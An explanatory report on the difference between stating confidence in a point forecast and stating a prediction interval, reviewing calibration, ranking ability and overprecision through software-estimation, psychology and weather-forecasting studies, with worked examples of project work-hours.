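# Confidence and uncertainty in numerical forecasts: ranking which predictions to trust and stating ranges

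## Two questions to ask about a predicted number

People usually forecast a quantity as a single figure, called a point forecast. For example, a manager predicts that a software project will take 1,000 work-hours, and that figure goes into the budget. A point forecast doesn't show how far the actual number might stray from it, so people who rely on forecasts often also ask "How sure are you of that figure?" or "What range might the actual number fall in?"

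In everyday speech the two questions are nearly interchangeable. Peterson and Pitz (1988), in *Confidence, Uncertainty, and the Use of Information*, distinguish the answers by defining uncertainty as a person's "beliefs about possible values for the quantity" and confidence as "the belief that a given prediction is correct". A manager states confidence by replying "about 70% sure" and uncertainty by replying "somewhere between 700 and 1,500 hours". If the manager adds a probability to the range, say 90%, the range becomes a prediction interval and the 90% is its confidence level. That term is confusing because a confidence level is part of a statement of uncertainty as Peterson and Pitz define it.

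"Confidence" has a different meaning in national security analysis. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it. An analyst might put the chance of a coup at 60% and still have little confidence in that estimate, because the evidence is thin or new information could easily change it. Confidence in Peterson and Pitz's sense is closer to the 60% than to the analyst's confidence in that estimate.

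An older distinction is between uncertainty from missing knowledge and uncertainty from chance. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, group Peterson and Pitz with writers who separate reasoning about a single case from reasoning about a class of possible outcomes. They report that speakers tend to say "I am 90% sure" when thinking of missing knowledge and "there's a 90% chance" when thinking of luck. This distinction only partly overlaps with the one between confidence and uncertainty. The manager may not know whether the client has settled on a design, and cannot know who will fall ill in March. Both gaps make the estimate of 1,000 hours less trustworthy and widen its range.

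### What counts as correct

Putting a number on confidence requires deciding what "correct" means. For some quantities this is easy. *Capturing Richer Information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2020), a study of survey answers given as ranges, uses the total of two fair dice as an example. The total must lie between 2 and 12, and the best single guess, 7, is exactly right one time in six.

Work-hours are different because time is continuous. For any ordinary spread of beliefs, the probability that a project takes exactly 1,000 hours is zero, and the probability that it takes 1,000 hours to the nearest hour is still very small. So a manager who is "70% sure of 1,000" must mean something like 1,000 give or take a margin. The 70% has no definite meaning until the manager names that margin, such as 10% (900 to 1,100 hours).

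Listeners sometimes judge how accurate a forecast is meant to be by how round the number is. Jørgensen, a researcher on software estimation, points out that an estimate of 975 work-hours implies greater expected accuracy than one of 1,000. But software professionals used precision this way in only a minority of the projects he examined, so a listener may infer an accuracy from "975" that the forecaster never intended.

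### One set of beliefs, two answers

Suppose the manager's beliefs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1,000 hours and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 200 hours. Both answers come from this curve.

Confidence is the share of the curve between 900 and 1,100 hours, which is about 38% because those limits lie half a standard deviation from the mean. A looser tolerance of 25% raises the share to about 79%. To find the range, we start with a probability, say 90%, and find the limits that leave 5% of the curve on each side. They lie 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, at about 671 and 1,329 hours.

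A reader can ask for the probability that the outcome will fall within given limits (confidence), or for the limits that will contain it with a given probability (an interval). If the distribution is normal and centred on the forecast, either answer determines the other. For example, if a manager forecasts 1,000 hours and is 60% sure that the actual figure will be within 10% of that, the standard deviation is about 119 hours and the 90% interval is roughly 805 to 1,195 hours.

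With other distribution shapes, confidence in the predicted number is less closely tied to the width of the interval. A second manager might also give a 38% chance to 900–1,100 hours but expect any trouble to be expensive, giving 5% to less than 900 hours, 52% to between 1,100 and 2,000, and 5% to more than 2,000. The two managers are equally confident in 1,000, but the second one's 90% interval runs from 900 to 2,000. Anyone deciding how much money to hold in reserve needs the interval, which can't be calculated from the 38% alone.

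Even so, some pairs of answers don't fit any probability distribution. A forecaster cannot coherently be 95% sure that the true number will be between 900 and 1,100 hours and also believe that there is a 5% chance of less than 600 and a 5% chance of more than 1,400. Experiments can test whether people's answers are coherent. Peterson and Pitz distinguished confidence from uncertainty because information affected the two differently in four experiments. Ellerby and colleagues likewise warn that reported confidence may depend on different factors from the width of the range a person gives.

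### Scoring the answers

Evaluating forecasts requires a batch of them, because one outcome shows very little about whether the forecasts are sound. If the project takes 1,400 hours, a 90% interval that stopped at 1,329 has missed, but about one in ten sound 90% intervals should miss.

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of intervals in the batch that contained the outcome. In *Better Sure than Safe*, a set of studies of software estimates, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken give the example of a developer who states intervals for 100 tasks and captures the actual effort in 68 of them, a hit rate of 68%. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so calibrated 90% intervals have a hit rate of 90%. Confidence can be calibrated too. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of ten predictions,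 each held with a confidence of 0.8, of which eight should be correct. If a manager gives each of 100 point forecasts a 38% chance of landing within 10%, about 38 should do so.

A small batch of forecasts can be misleading. Even if a forecaster's 90% intervals are well calibrated, eight or fewer out of ten will contain the outcome about a quarter of the time, just by chance.

When hit rates fall well below the confidence level, the usual diagnosis is overprecision, or excessive certainty about a value. Moore and Healy introduced the term in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), after finding that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for several different errors. A student who thinks she got five quiz answers right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class did better, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is a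 separate error, which Moore and Healy define as a distribution of beliefs narrower than reality warrants. It can accompany a forecast that is too high, too low or right on average. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, describe the typical symptom as 90% intervals that contain the truth as little as 50% of the time.

A low hit rate alone does not show what went wrong. Suppose projects like the manager's really average 1,200 hours, with the same standard deviation of 200. The interval of 671 to 1,329 hours then has the right width but is too low, and such intervals capture only about 74% of outcomes. The manager was still surer of the range than the facts justified, but the remedy is to move the interval or allow for the chance that it is misplaced. General advice to "be less certain" would not identify this error.

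A good hit rate also doesn't guarantee that a forecaster is useful. Someone who knows nothing can score 90% by making nine intervals in ten extremely wide. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also measure relative width, the distance between the two limits divided by the point forecast. The 671-to-1,329 interval has a relative width of 0.66. If two developers have nearly equal hit rates but one gives intervals half as wide, that developer's intervals are more useful for planning.

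The second question is whether a forecaster can tell good forecasts from bad ones. Ranking ability is how well differences in stated confidence, or in interval width, match differences in forecast error. Jørgensen and colleagues measure it by correlating the relative width of intervals with the accuracy of the point forecasts. They divide the error by the forecast or the outcome, whichever is smaller, so that a forecast three times too high and one three times too low both count as an error of 2. A project leader can treat a narrow interval as a reason to trust the estimate only if narrow intervals go with small errors in that organisation.

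Even for a perfect forecaster, the correlation between interval widths and the size of the errors in hours should not be expected to approach 1. Suppose half the tasks in a batch have a standard deviation of 100 hours, the other half have one of 300, and the forecaster knows which are which. If we pick one task of each kind, the more volatile one will still land closer to its forecast about one time in five. Across the whole batch, the correlation is only about 0.5. A modest correlation in real data may therefore reflect good judgment and noisy outcomes, particularly where the tasks do not differ much in difficulty.

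### Right level, wrong order, and the reverse

Calibration and ranking ability are separate skills, and a person can have either without the other. Calibration is about whether the stated probabilities or range widths are at the right level, while ranking ability is about whether they are in the right order.

If every task has a point forecast of 1,000 hours and outcomes follow a normal curve around it, the correct 90% intervals are plus or minus 164 hours for the steady tasks and plus or minus 493 for the volatile ones. If a forecaster halves every interval, those for the volatile tasks are still three times as wide as those for the steady tasks, so readers can tell just as well which forecasts to trust less. But the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals drops from 90% to about 59%.

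Another forecaster gives every task the same interval, plus or minus 384 hours. The interval captures nearly all of the steady tasks and about 80% of the volatile ones, for an average of 90%. The forecaster looks faultless by hit rate alone, but the intervals don't help tell the tasks apart.

| Intervals | Steady tasks (SD 100 hours) | Volatile tasks (SD 300 hours) | Overall hit rate | Order of the tasks |
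|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 90% intervals | ±164 | ±493 | 90% | Kept |
| All intervals halved | ±82 | ±247 | 59% | Kept |
| Same interval for all | ±384 | ±384 | 90% | Lost |

The same problem occurs in machine learning, where researchers call the ability to rank or classify cases discrimination. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) notes that strong discrimination neither requires nor implies good calibration. In an extreme example from *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2022) generated 50,000 artificial data points whose real spread varied from point to point, and assigned each prediction a stated spread at random. After a standard correction, fitted on 6,000 separate points, the stated percentiles matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly, although the stated spreads still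 bore no relation to the real ones.

Levi and colleagues propose a stricter test, which groups predictions by their stated spread and checks whether the actual errors in each group are as large as stated. Random spreads fail this test. A forecast that gives every case the same spread can still pass, because all the cases fall into one group and the stated spread may match that group's average error. Levi and colleagues therefore also measure how much the stated spreads vary.

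The halved intervals are also easier for someone else to repair than the uniform ones. A recipient with a record of past outcomes can double them. Levi and colleagues correct overconfident models in this way, multiplying every stated spread by one constant. Multiplying the uniform intervals by a constant can't fix them, because they contain no information about which tasks are volatile.

The repair works only if the intervals have the right proportions as well as the right order. If the forecaster had halved the steady intervals and quartered the volatile ones, the volatile tasks would still have the wider intervals. Doubling every interval would then fix the steady tasks, but the volatile ones would have a hit rate of only 59%.

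### The claim about practitioners

A common claim is that professional forecasters can rank their predictions by reliability but cannot state sound ranges around them. Ellis-Braithwaite, Lock and colleagues (2013) applied this claim in *Towards an Approach for Analysing the Strategic Alignment of Software Requirements*. Working with Rolls-Royce, they designed diagrams that trace how a software feature serves business goals. Each link in a diagram carries a prediction, for instance that faster design work will save the labour of two full-time staff. They could have recorded a range, such as "two, plus or minus one", but chose to record confidence instead, reasoning that "practitioners can judge which of their predictions are more uncertain" but find it difficult to quantify the interval. They cite one live experiment from 2011 for this finding.

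Ellis-Braithwaite and colleagues use a confidence scale with four steps. A prediction with no supporting evidence or calculations scores 0.25, one with reliable secondary sources 0.75, and one with multiple primary sources 1. Users can multiply each predicted benefit by its score. In one example, a goal requires a 33% cut in design time, and two improvements are predicted to cut it by 20% and 13%. With scores of 1 and 0.75, the total comes to 29.75%, which puts the goal in doubt. They warn that the result is not an expected value, because the scores are not probabilities. A probability would measure how often the predicted benefit would appear if the company built the feature many times, which is harder to estimate.

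If a confidence score of 0.75 means only "reliable secondary sources", no outcome can show that 0.75 was too high. We can only check whether predictions with high scores do better than predictions with low ones. 90% intervals face a much harder test, because about 90% of them have to contain the true value. So people may appear good at confidence and bad at ranges only because whoever compared the two judged confidence by ranking and ranges by hit rate. A fair comparison has four parts.

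| | Order | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a point forecast | Do the forecasts that people trust more turn out closer? | Do forecasts with a stated 40% chance of landing within 10% do so 40% of the time? |
| Range around it | Do wider intervals go with larger errors? | Do 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes? |

According to the claim, people should succeed in the "order" column and fail in the bottom right cell. The claim doesn't cover the top right cell, where forecasters attach actual probabilities to their point forecasts. If people do well there, the difficulty is specific to ranges, and asking about confidence avoids it. If they do as badly there as with ranges, they have trouble stating probabilities at all, and replacing the interval with a confidence score only hides the problem.

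## Experiments that vary what the forecaster knows

A forecaster who learns something useful about a project should become more confident in the estimate and narrow the range around it. If the forecaster's beliefs follow a normal curve centred on the estimate, one change implies the other. Psychologists have tested whether people behave this way by varying what forecasters know. In different experiments, they have changed how many facts people have about the case, compared experts with novices, and told people how their earlier forecasts turned out.

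### Facts about the case

Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, had people predict a set of similar quantities and varied how much information they had. Participants gave either a point estimate or a 90% interval. As in earlier studies, the intervals were too narrow. With more information, participants gave wider intervals, indicating less certainty, and made more accurate predictions. Together, these changes reduced overconfidence.

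In four experiments published in 1988, Peterson and Pitz found that more information raised people's confidence that a given prediction was correct, but also increased their uncertainty about which values were possible. They note that the increase in uncertainty is inconsistent with statistical theory.

Suppose that completed projects average 1,000 hours with a standard deviation of 200, so the variance (the standard deviation squared) is 40,000. A manager knows how many screens the new program will have, which accounts for 20% of the variance between projects. The remaining variance is 32,000, so the standard deviation of the manager's errors is about 179 hours and a sound 90% interval is plus or minus 294 hours. The manager then learns who is on the team and how old the database is, and the three facts together account for 50% of the variance between projects. The standard deviation of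 the errors falls by about 21%, to 141 hours, and the sound 90% interval shrinks to plus or minus 233 hours.

This holds only on average, because a single fact can rightly widen a range. Suppose half of all projects start with a settled design and have a standard deviation of 100 hours, while the other half start without one and have a standard deviation of 300. Before finding out which kind this project is, the manager faces a standard deviation of about 224 hours. Learning that the design is still open should raise it to 300, but learning that it is settled, which is just as likely, should cut it to 100. Over many projects, the extra fact can't leave a well-informed manager less certain on average, so facts that rightly widen individual ranges don't explain why ranges generally widened.

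Peterson and Pitz propose that people use information differently when they state a range than when they state confidence in a prediction. When people state a range, they use the facts to think of possible outcomes, and their uncertainty depends on how many different predictions they can come up with. When they state confidence, they use the facts to evaluate a prediction they already have, relying on noticeable features of the situation that they believe affect accuracy.

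A manager who knows only the number of screens may remember one similar program, which took 1,000 hours. After learning about the team and the old database, the manager also remembers a job the same people finished in 700 hours and another that took 1,600. The manager's range now has to cover more values. But when asked how sure they are of 1,000 hours, the manager feels more confident with three facts than with one.

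The two answers can be consistent if the shape of a person's probability distribution changes, but Peterson and Pitz's explanation doesn't require that. It implies that people don't derive both answers from a single distribution, so a person's confidence may be a poor guide to the range they would give.

The effect on confidence also depended on whether people could make comparisons. Information raised confidence most when the same people saw different amounts of it. Making the task look harder lowered confidence when the same people saw easier and harder versions, but not when separate groups each saw one version. So a manager rating twenty of their own estimates can compare them and give the harder ones lower confidence ratings, but a director who hears "70% sure" from one manager and "80% sure" from another can't assume that the second project is easier to predict.

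### Whether wider ranges were a mistake

People whose first intervals are sound should narrow them as they learn more. The intervals in the 1986 experiment were too narrow to begin with, so a good response to new information would be different. Suppose the manager who knew only the number of screens gave a 90% interval of plus or minus 150 hours instead of 294. Intervals that narrow would capture only about 60% of outcomes. The table shows what could happen once the manager has all three facts.

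| Response to the new facts | Interval | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Narrows the interval by 21%, in line with theory | ±119 | 60% |
| Leaves the interval alone | ±150 | 71% |
| Widens the interval by a fifth | ±180 | 80% |
| Gives the correct interval | ±233 | 90% |

People gave intervals that were too narrow when they knew little. Narrowing an interval by the theoretically correct proportion as they learn more preserves that error. Keeping the width the same improves the hit rate because the forecasts are better, and widening the interval improves it further. Peterson and Pitz report both better predictions and wider intervals. Widening was a mistake only by the standard of a forecaster whose first interval was the right width.

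People with less information also gave more extreme estimates. When a clue is weak, a good forecast stays close to the average. If the number of screens explains only 20% of the variance in hours, the correlation between the two is about 0.45. The best forecast for a program whose screen count is two standard deviations above average is then about 1,179 hours. A manager who assumes the hours will also be two standard deviations above average will forecast 1,400. Forecasts made this way have errors with a standard deviation of about 210 hours, slightly worse than forecasting the average of 1,000 every time. People who make extreme forecasts from weak evidence need especially wide ranges, but these participants gave especially narrow ones.

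### Confidence rises faster than accuracy

Extra information made ranges better calibrated in the 1986 experiment, but it can make stated confidence worse. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winners of games and the point spread without knowing which schools were playing. They first predicted each game from six performance statistics for each team, such as average yards gained. They then predicted it four more times, receiving six more statistics before each prediction, for a total of 30.

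With six statistics, forecasters picked the winner 63% of the time and were 68% confident on average. With 30, they were right 67% of the time and 79% confident, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from five percentage points to twelve. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the limits on their ability to use additional information. Markman adds that more statistics give people more freedom to pick the ones that fit what they already believe.

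The football result doesn't directly contradict Peterson and Pitz's result for ranges, because the tasks differ. A person who guesses which of two teams will win is right about half the time, but guessing a quantity has no such minimum accuracy. In both sets of experiments, confidence rose with information, and the football studies show that it can rise much more than the facts justify.

This is a problem for scales that assign higher confidence to predictions backed by more evidence, such as the four-step scale that Ellis-Braithwaite and colleagues use. Ranking the 30-statistic football predictions above the six-statistic ones would put them in the right order, but a large difference in confidence would correspond to a small difference in accuracy. The order can also be wrong. In a betting experiment with real money, reported in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less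 when they knew the teams' names, yet still believed that the names improved their predictions.

### Experts and novices

Knowing a field differs from receiving a few more facts about one case. An expert can rule out values as well as think of new ones, so might give narrower ranges that are still sound. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested this with 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 40 quantities, half about the IT industry and half about the university. The quantities included the percentage of the university's students who were graduate students (13.9%) and the number of personal computers shipped worldwide in 2001 (134 million). The researchers told participants to expect about four misses in 40.

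Each group was expert on one half of the questions and novice on the other, so McKenzie and colleagues could separate the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, such as the professionals' greater age. If professionals gave wider intervals than students on both halves, that would not count as an effect of expertise.

For questions with a percentage as the answer, the experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowered it by nearly as much.

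This looks like good ranking with bad calibration. On these questions, the group with the smaller error also gave narrower intervals on average, so a reader could have used width to decide whose estimate to trust. But it would have been badly wrong to treat either group's intervals as 90% intervals. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work by Yaniv and Foster, who found a similar pattern among novices. When people's midpoints were closer to the truth, their intervals were narrower, and the hit rate stayed roughly constant.

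The pattern was weaker for questions that asked for a quantity other than a percentage. Experts again had smaller errors, but they did not give narrower intervals overall, and their hit rate was 43%, versus 36% for novices. On the IT questions, the students gave narrower intervals than the professionals despite having larger errors. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the numbers caused this. The correct answers to these IT questions averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions, and a novice may struggle to make a range wide enough on that scale.

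Expertise narrowed the ranges people gave for percentages, whereas extra information widened the ranges in Peterson and Pitz's experiments. This may be because expertise helps people rule out values, while a list of facts about an unfamiliar case may only suggest more possibilities. For example, a student who has spent two years on campus can dismiss the idea that 60% of the students are graduates. No experiment here compared the two kinds of knowledge directly, and the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

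McKenzie and colleagues tested knowledge of a subject rather than practice at forecasting it. Students do not normally estimate how many of their classmates are biology majors. Evidence about people doing something closer to their own work is mixed:

- Önkal and colleagues compared experts and novices in predicting exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The experts made better point predictions, but their 90% intervals were no narrower and did no better, with hit rates of 40% to 56% across the two groups.
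- Yates and colleagues found graduate finance students more overconfident about stock prices than undergraduates. These students assigned probabilities to fixed ranges of price change instead of stating their own ranges.
- Tomassini and colleagues studied auditors judging account balances. The auditors' 98% intervals had a hit rate of 93%, far better than usual, and their 50% and 80% intervals were too wide. But the experimenters had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so the credit may belong to the training.

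In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower intervals with midpoints closer to the truth. They also expected the experts' intervals to contain the truth about 75% of the time, but the actual figure was 44%. For novices they guessed 48%, which was much closer to the actual 41%. People seem to know that experts are more accurate and to assume, wrongly, that experts' ranges are also much more reliable. The students assumed this even about their own group, expecting other students to do well on questions about their university.

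### Noise in the data

Some quantities are harder to predict than others, for experts and novices alike. To rank forecasts well, people must notice these differences. Experiments with time series (records of one quantity over time, such as monthly sales) give them a fair chance to, because the noise is visible as scatter in the past figures.

Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 business students 18 artificial tests of this kind. The tests combined three categories of trend, three levels of randomness and two ways of presenting the graph. Each student made a forecast and put an interval around it. Lawrence and Makridakis compared the answers with those from simple regression, a standard method that fits a straight line to the past figures.

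In regression, the width of a prediction interval is proportional to the scatter of past figures around the line. It also depends on how many figures there are and how far ahead the forecast reaches, but not on the steepness of the line, which only moves the interval up or down. If sales rise by exactly 50 units every month, the next month is as easy to predict as if they had stayed flat.

The students adjusted their intervals strongly for the trend but too little for the randomness. They adjusted their point forecasts for randomness much as regression did, so their difficulty was specifically in judging from the visible scatter how wide an interval should be.

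Forecasters who respond too little to noise can still give the noisier series the wider interval, so a reader can tell which forecast is shakier. But the widths are in the wrong proportions, so multiplying them all by the same number won't correct them. The strong response to trend is also a problem because a steady series with a steep trend may get a different width from an equally steady flat one.

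Bretschneider and Straussman (1992), in *Statistical laws of confidence versus behavioral response*, found a similar split in a small experiment on public management decisions. Participants understood that a wider interval is more likely to contain the answer and that a narrower one is more informative, but they could not use evidence about the variance to decide how wide to make the interval. The researchers conclude that people need an outside source of calibration, which for a time series could be as simple as a calculation from past errors.

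Both experiments are evidence against part of the common claim about practitioners. If people judged well which forecasts were less certain and only failed to put numbers on the difference, the relative widths of their intervals should have been right. These students had the information they needed but gave it too little weight.

### Feedback on software estimates

People may state poor probabilities because they rarely find out how their earlier ones turned out. In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen ran two studies that should have made learning easy. Software developers received small programming tasks one at a time. For each task, they estimated the most likely effort, did the work and immediately saw how far off their estimate was.

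A computer program, rather than the developers, calculated three ranges from each estimate: 90% to 110% of the estimate, 60% to 150%, and 50% to 200%. For an estimate of ten hours, these are 9 to 11 hours, 6 to 15 hours, and 5 to 20 hours. In the first study, developers stated the probability that the actual effort would fall inside each range, picking from nine values between 0 and 100%. In this report's terms, they were stating confidence in a point forecast with an explicit margin, which the common claim lacks.

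For the first study, Gruschke and Jørgensen chose five student developers for their skill in the programming language Java. Each completed between 14 and 18 tasks over five working days, such as writing a program that plays, loops and stops an audio file. The tasks did not build on one another, so doing one gave no special insight into the next. In the second study, ten professional consultants each made the same five changes to an existing website, taking between about 11.5 and 45.5 hours in total. Gruschke and Jørgensen paid everyone and tested every program before accepting it.

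The table gives the average stated probability, followed by the share of tasks that actually fell within the range.

| | 90–110% of estimate | 60–150% of estimate | 50–200% of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first five tasks | 50% stated, 16% actual | 82% stated, 68% actual | 96% stated, 92% actual |
| Students, last five tasks | 43% stated, 8% actual | 80% stated, 64% actual | 96% stated, 88% actual |
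| Professionals, tasks 1–3 | 56% stated, 7% actual | 80% stated, 50% actual | 94% stated, 60% actual |
| Professionals, tasks 4–5 | 62% stated, 35% actual | 81% stated, 70% actual | 91% stated, 80% actual |

The students were as overconfident at the end as at the beginning. They thought an estimate had about an even chance of landing within 10%, but this happened in only four of the first 25 cases and two of the last 25. Their probabilities were much more accurate for the widest range, where a high probability happened to be correct.

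The professionals seem to have improved. Their stated probabilities hardly changed, but their average error fell from 74% of the actual effort on the first three tasks to 28% on the last two, probably because they now knew the website better. Gruschke and Jørgensen see little sign that the developers had learned to judge uncertainty. They also consider a more generous reading, in which the developers accepted that they had been wrong before and rightly expected to do better. In that case, the developers were partly justified in keeping their probabilities the same, although these were still too high.

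Most of the professionals also tended to underestimate the work, which explains some of the misses. Better estimates would have helped as much as lower confidence, as in the earlier example where the intervals were too low.

The averages don't show how individuals differed. Gruschke and Jørgensen judge that three of the five students improved on at least one of the ranges, but perhaps only one of the ten professionals did. That developer initially gave the middle range a 75% chance, but lowered this to 40% and 50% for the last two tasks, close to his hit rate of 40%. He said in an interview that he had become "more humble". He did not improve on every range, however. He gave the narrowest range a chance of between 5% and 20%, though two of his five tasks fell inside it.

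#### How the developers set their probabilities

Gruschke and Jørgensen identified three strategies from the developers' comments, interviews and behaviour. Some developers compared their stated probabilities with their past hit rate. If 30% of earlier tasks had come within 10% of the estimate, the next probability should be near 30%. Some recalled one or two similar tasks and used the errors on those. Others went by what felt right.

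The developers who used an explicit strategy, based on hit rates or similar past tasks, did better. Across both studies, five of the six developers who improved or ended up with the most realistic probabilities had used such a strategy. Of the other nine, seven had relied mostly on intuition. Gruschke and Jørgensen take this as support for explicit strategies, but warn that the samples are small and that something else may explain the link.

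The comparison is also partly circular. When it was unclear which strategy a student was using, the researchers checked whether large errors had led to lower confidence on later tasks. But lowering confidence after large errors is much of learning from feedback, so some students may have been classified as strategic because they had learned. One researcher classified the strategies without seeing how realistic the probabilities were, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

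The interviews suggest another reason feedback failed. Developers usually counted a task that ended five minutes outside a range as a hit, and they often dismissed very large overruns as exceptions that were irrelevant to future tasks. A developer who judges past ranges this way can conclude that their record supports high confidence.

Gruschke and Jørgensen also considered replacing judgment with a simple rule that sets the next probability equal to the past hit rate. An informal check suggested that this would have improved the students' probabilities on average, but not those of the professionals. The professionals had at most four earlier tasks to average, and their estimates were improving as they worked, so their past hit rate would have been out of date.

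#### Which estimates they trusted

Gruschke and Jørgensen used the same data to test whether developers could tell their good estimates from their bad ones. They calculated the correlation between each developer's stated probability and the size of the error. If developers could tell, the correlation should be negative, because higher confidence would go with smaller errors.

Most of the correlations were close to zero or positive, which, taken at face value, means that these developers trusted the wrong estimates. For the narrowest range, the five students had correlations of 0.19, 0.11, −0.33, 0.16 and 0.48. Only two of the ten professionals had negative correlations for all three ranges, and another had a correlation of 0.8 for two of the ranges.

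Each of the professionals' figures is weak evidence on its own, because with only five tasks, a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 occurs by chance about four times in ten. The students' tasks were also similar in type and complexity, so even a perfect judge would have had little to rank. Gruschke and Jørgensen mention a field study of 70 projects, where the work varied more and the correlation was −0.26.

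They also suggest why so many correlations had the wrong sign. Developers often reacted strongly to the task they had just finished, becoming more confident after an accurate estimate and less confident after a poor one. In a short series, this can make the ranking worse even when the developer is trying to learn from the latest result. If one of five errors is larger than the average of all five, the other four must average less than that. A developer who loses confidence after a poor estimate will therefore tend to do so just before a better one.

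These studies found that forecasters were overconfident in the probabilities they attached to a point forecast, and found little evidence that they could rank which forecasts to trust. If the common claim about practitioners is right, it must hold in settings where the forecasts differ more in difficulty than they did in these studies.

### Where feedback worked

Other experiments show that people can learn from feedback under better conditions. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (Bolger and Önkal-Atay, 2004), people gave ranges for the future values of time series, received feedback, and then gave ranges for new series. The series varied in noise, trend and the scale of the graph. People were overconfident at first and significantly better calibrated after the feedback.

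Bolger and Önkal-Atay found that people improved mainly by learning to judge how noisy each series was, rather than by hedging with huge intervals and very high probabilities for everything. Learning to judge noise is better than hedging because it improves both calibration and ranking. It also corrects the weakness that Lawrence and Makridakis had found.

The results may differ from those of the software studies because forecasters could see the noise in each time series. After a miss, a forecaster can look back at the graph and notice that the scatter was a sign of uncertainty. A developer who overruns by 40% learns only the size of the overrun. The task description may have given no sign of it, and the next task has a different description. This comparison is only suggestive, since the experiments also differed in their participants and in whether people were predicting their own work.

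The form of the feedback also matters. Sieck and Arkes ran three experiments in which people used five clues to judge whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They performed worse than the equation and were highly overconfident. In the first two experiments, neither telling them the outcomes nor giving them feedback on their calibration reduced their overconfidence. In the third, an enhanced version of the calibration feedback reduced it and led people to rely more on the equation, which improved their judgments.

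### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters get feedback every day. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) worked with four forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Denver, who averaged 26 years of experience in weather forecasting and nearly six in giving probabilities. Between August 1972 and March 1973, the forecasters predicted high and low temperatures as part of their normal shifts. All four began with a median, the temperature they thought the actual figure was equally likely to fall above or below.

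Two of them then stated ranges. They split the temperatures below the median into two parts that seemed equally likely, split the lower part again in the same way, and did the same above the median. This gave them a 50% interval and a 75% interval from even-odds judgments alone. Finally, they checked whether the temperature seemed as likely to fall inside the 50% interval as outside it, and three times as likely to fall inside the 75% interval as outside it, and revised their answers if not.

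Over 132 forecasts, the forecasters' 50% intervals contained the temperature 45.5% of the time and their 75% intervals 73.5% of the time, both close to the stated probabilities. Their 50% intervals were also narrow, averaging 6.2°F, compared with 14.8°F for intervals that Murphy and Winkler calculated from five years of past temperatures.

The other two forecasters used fixed ranges of 5°F and 9°F centred on their median, and stated the probability that the temperature would fall inside. They were overconfident, giving the 5°F ranges an average probability of 60% when 46% contained the temperature, and the 9°F ranges 80% when 66% did. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 14 percentage points over 122 forecasts. One of these forecasters tended to guess about 1.5°F too low, which is small compared with the typical miss of nearly 4°F.

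The forecasters who stated ranges had the level of confidence about right, and those who stated confidence had it too high, which is almost the reverse of the common claim. Murphy and Winkler expected wider intervals to go with larger errors but found only a weak relationship. The forecasters also made little allowance for how far ahead they were looking. Their 50% intervals averaged 6.4°F for forecasts 24 hours ahead and 6.1°F for forecasts 12 hours ahead. Their overall hit rate was good, but the 24-hour intervals were too narrow. These contained the temperature only 39% of the time, which implies a hit rate of about 52% for the 12-hour intervals.

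The forecasters who stated probabilities also showed some ability to rank their predictions. Their errors tended to be smaller when they gave a range a higher probability, though their hit rates rose only weakly with the probabilities.

Long experience and quick feedback probably helped the forecasters who gave sound ranges, but the overconfident pair had both too, so these can't be the whole explanation. The difference may come from how Murphy and Winkler asked the question. It may also come from the forecasters themselves, because only two used each method and none used both.

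## Experiments that ask for the same belief in different forms

The two Denver forecasters who stated sound ranges are unusual. People's 90% intervals usually contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa documented this problem in 1969, in work on training people to assess probabilities. They asked people for five figures about each of ten quantities, such as the percentage of first-year students who preferred bourbon to scotch. Two of the figures were quartiles, a low value with a 25% chance that the truth was lower and a high value with a 25% chance that it was higher. The two quartiles form a 50% interval (Block and Harper, 1991, *Overconfidence in Estimation*), so half of the true values should have fallen between them, but only about 33% did.

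Alpert and Raiffa thought that advising people to widen every range wasn't good enough, because the errors varied a great deal between questions and between people. Later researchers tried changing the question instead, comparing methods of elicitation, which are structured ways of asking people to state their beliefs as numbers. The table shows how each method might work for the manager who has forecast 1,000 hours.

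| Method | Question to the manager | What the answer expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast with a score | How many hours will it take, and how good is the evidence for that figure? | Confidence |
| Interval production | What range are you 90% sure contains the actual hours? | A range |
| Separate limits | What figure are you 95% sure the project will exceed? What figure are you 95% sure it won't exceed? | A range |
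| Interval evaluation | How likely is the project to take between 500 and 2,000 hours? | Confidence, with a stated margin |
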